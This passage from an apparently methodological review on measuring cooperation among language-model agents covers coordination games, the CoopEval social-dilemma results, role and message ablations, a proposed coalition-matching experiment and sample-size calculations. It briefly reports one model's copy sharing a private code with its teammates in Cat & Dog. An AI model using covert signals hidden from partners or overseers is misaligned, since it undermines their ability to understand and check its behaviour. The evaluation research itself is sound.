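| Order 1 | 70 | 70 |
| Order 2 | 75 | 73 |
| Another adaptive agent of the same version | 0 | 68.2 |

A score of 70 means the pair lost one round before it coordinated. Two Follow-the-Leader agents never coordinated, because each kept adjusting to a partner that was adjusting in the same way. Two Hedge agents avoid this problem because their random choices eventually differ.

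The first three partners in the table are the types that the adaptive agent assumes it might meet, so high scores with them are weak evidence of how it would do with others. Mu and colleagues also ran a smaller test in Overcooked that included two agents of other types, a planning program and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The adaptive agents took 48.1 and 49.2 steps on average. They were faster than the agents with fixed orders, which took between 56 and 65, but had no clear advantage over the agent trained by reinforcement learning, which took 49.1.

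The benefit of matching orders was also less clear in a game with three options and more random choices. Pairs with an order-1 agent as player 1 and an order-2 agent as player 2 scored 46.5, lower than four of the five supposedly mismatched pairings. Mu and colleagues changed the number of options and the randomness together, so the experiment can't show which change weakened the effect. All the language-model agents also used the same model, Llama 3.3 70B.

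### Payoffs in social dilemmas

The agents in Mu and colleagues' games share a goal, so the games test coordination but not whether an agent will give something up for the group. The contracts experiment that Tewolde reports does test this. It comes from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a larger benchmark built around four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma.

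They tested what happens when the rules give selfish agents a reason to cooperate:

- Repetition: the same agents play again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round, and can see what happened in the last three rounds.
- Reputation: agents change partners every round and can see a new partner's record. In a fuller version, they can also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
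- Mediation: agents may let a mediator choose for them. Its plan is public, and it might cooperate only if everyone has handed over the choice.
- Contracts: agents can agree to payments that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, the agents also propose the terms and vote on them.

Six language models played in every combination. The table uses the same scale as before, from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). Its last column gives the average after the simulated selection.

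| Rules | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.227 | – |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, reputation with fuller records, mediation and contracts. But universal defection is still an equilibrium, so one couldn't predict from the proof how the models would behave. The same models cooperated much more when they kept the same partner than when partners changed. With changing partners, they even cooperated less with an agent that had cooperated in the last round than with one with no record.

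These payoffs can distinguish a pair that predictably cooperates from one that predictably defects, which the fraction of trust members (FTM) can't do. But researchers should use the group's average payoff, not just one agent's, because a high individual score can come from payments by others. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had simply cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.557.

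The benchmark does not show how the models would behave outside these games. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own points, and the agents' stated reasons for cooperating were mostly selfish. The results therefore support claims about the effects of the rules more than claims about a general willingness to help. The researchers also ran each combination only three times and relied on averages across many combinations.

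To test matched software teams in this way, researchers would have to create a conflict of interest. For example, they could reward each engineer for finishing its own function quickly, so that time spent fixing a colleague's bug helped the team but reduced the engineer's own reward. The code's pass rate would then measure how well the team did under that conflict.

### Removing members, messages and partners

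The comparisons so far show whether one kind of team does better than another. To find out which parts of a team matter, researchers can remove or replace one part and measure how much the result changes.

Dylan and colleagues did this with the roles in their team, which had a planner, an executor that chose the actions, and a critic. They tested their prompts one role at a time and found that the executor's prompt accounted for all the improvement. The planner contributed 537 times during the test and the critic 163 times, but by the researchers' measure neither ever changed the executor's decision. The team's success rate alone would not have shown this. The team ran on a small model with 7 billion parameters, so planners and critics on stronger models may be more useful.

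Removing a single agent can also make it look unimportant when it isn't. If two reviewers would each catch the same bugs, the team still catches them after losing either reviewer, but could miss them after losing both. Researchers therefore need to remove agents together as well as separately, and to give the remaining agents the computation that the removed ones would have used.

To test whether communication helps, researchers can block messages or replace them with irrelevant ones. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi replaced them in a task where five agents had to choose among four candidates. All five saw the same four clues, which pointed to the wrong candidate. Each also saw two of six further clues, which pointed to the right one, so the agents could find the answer by sharing their clues. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

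| Condition | Correct, per cent |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the clues | 92.5 |
| Five agents, irrelevant messages | 24.8 |
| Five agents, real messages | 18.2 |
| Vote on 30 answers, no messages | 1.0 |
| Guessing at random | 25.0 |

The debate with real messages beat the silent vote by 17 points with almost the same number of tokens. This gain is not good evidence that the agents pooled their clues, because the other rows show that agents that received messages about a different problem did even better, and that neither group beat random guessing.

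The agents tended to begin with the wrong candidate, so anything that made them change their minds could raise the score. In a further analysis, an agent whose four colleagues all named the wrong candidate abandoned that candidate 63 per cent of the time after irrelevant messages, but only 4 per cent after real ones. Only 6 per cent of problems had every agent mentioning all its private clues. The comparison isn't perfect, because the debates with irrelevant messages used 48 per cent more tokens, but the real messages clearly didn't do what they were supposed to do.

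Swapping a partner tests whether a team depends on a particular member. The replacement should be about as good at the task as the original when working alone, or the score may fall only because the replacement is less skilled. Even then, a fall could mean that the old partner shared a private code with its teammates, as Gemini 3 Pro's copy did in Cat & Dog. Researchers can check this by letting the new partner practise with the team and measuring whether the score recovers.

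### A better test of coalition matching

A better version of the 2024 experiment would test a specific claim, such as "teams solve more programming problems if we choose engineers whom the manager can predict". The engineers in the pool would need to differ in skill and predictability, since matching can't help if they are all alike.

The researchers would first give the manager and every engineer a set of practice problems. They would use these to measure the manager's prediction errors and each engineer's skill, to set the tolerance, and to choose the teams. Then they would freeze all of these choices and give every arm of the experiment the same new problems:

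- Predictability: the method chooses the engineers, as in the 2024 study.
- Random: the researchers draw the same number of engineers by lot.
- Skill alone: the researchers choose the engineers who solved the most practice problems.
- Single agent: the best engineer works alone with as many tokens as the predictability team uses.

The managers in the first three arms would have the same instructions, including those about theory of mind, and the same number of rounds. Each arm would submit one program per problem. The single agent could write several programs but would have to choose one without seeing the hidden tests.

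The primary outcome, fixed in advance, would be the share of new problems on which the submitted program passes every hidden test. The researchers would also fix the order of the comparisons, comparing the predictability teams first with the random teams, then with the teams chosen by skill, and finally with the single agent. If they stop at the first comparison that isn't significant, they can use the usual 5 per cent threshold for each comparison without raising the overall risk of a false positive.

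Each comparison would support a stronger claim than the one before. Beating random teams would show that the choice of engineers matters. Beating the teams chosen by skill would show that predictability matters in addition to skill. Beating the single agent would show that the team achieved more than its best member could alone, which the definition of cooperation requires. The researchers would also report FTM on the new problems, counting every engineer in the pool, as a sanity check. They could then replace some of the manager's messages with irrelevant ones to find out whether any advantage came from communication.

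A debate version of the experiment would need to hide from the judge which experimental arm produced each speech. The researchers would remove the agents' names and any mention of theory of mind, have each team argue both sides, and vary who speaks last. The judge should come from a different model family from the debaters, and people should judge a sample of the same debates without seeing the model's verdicts.

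#### How many problems the test needs

Suppose the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5 per cent threshold. If the arms work on different problems, the number of problems each arm needs is approximately

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The 2024 study reported pass rates of 85.4 and 90.0 per cent on HumanEval, which give

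$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{0.125 + 0.090}{0.046^2} \approx 800$$

Detecting the rise in the debate win rate from 62.22 to 68.89 per cent also requires about 800 independent verdicts per arm, and detecting the gain on MBPP requires about 1,050 problems. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so an unpaired test would have had about a one in four chance of detecting a true gain of 4.6 points there.

The researchers can manage with fewer problems if every arm works on the same ones and they compare the results problem by problem. Problems that both teams solve, or that both fail, don't help to show which team is better. In an unpaired test they still add noise, because one arm may happen to get more of the easy ones. A paired test removes this noise by counting only the problems that exactly one team solves. Let *q* be the share of such problems and *d* the difference between the two success rates. The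 number of problems is then approximately

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{q - d^2}{d^2}$$

For a difference of 4.6 points, this gives:

| Problems that exactly one team solves, per cent | Problems needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 180 |
| 10 | 360 |
| 15 | 550 |
| 22 | 800 |

The last row is roughly what we would see if one team's success on a problem were unrelated to the other's, in which case pairing would not reduce the number of problems needed. Real teams usually find the same problems hard. In one of Tran and Kiela's comparisons, on 1,175 questions, only the single agent was right on 124, only the sequential team was right on 72, and both had the same result on the other 979. A paired test gives a *z* of 3.7, while an unpaired test on the same success rates gives 2.3. To detect a difference of that size, a new study would need about 660 questions with pairing and 1,700 per arm without it.

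These numbers assume that results for different problems are independent, but results from the same team are correlated. Even 800 problems would show only that one matched team was better than one random team, which could be due to chance in which engineers were drawn. The researchers should therefore repeat the matching with many pools of engineers. Suppose they use 40 pools with 20 problems each, and the results within a pool have a correlation of 0.02. The number of problems required then rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.02, or 1.38, from 800 to about 1,100, spread over 55 pools.

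They should also plan for a smaller gain than the 2024 study reported, because a small study is more likely to attract attention when luck has inflated its result. Detecting half the gain takes about four times as many problems. Harder problems would leave more room for teamwork to help, but the number of problems required also depends on the success rates. Detecting a rise from 50.0 to 54.6 per cent would take about 1,850 problems per arm without pairing, more than twice as many as the same gain on HumanEval.
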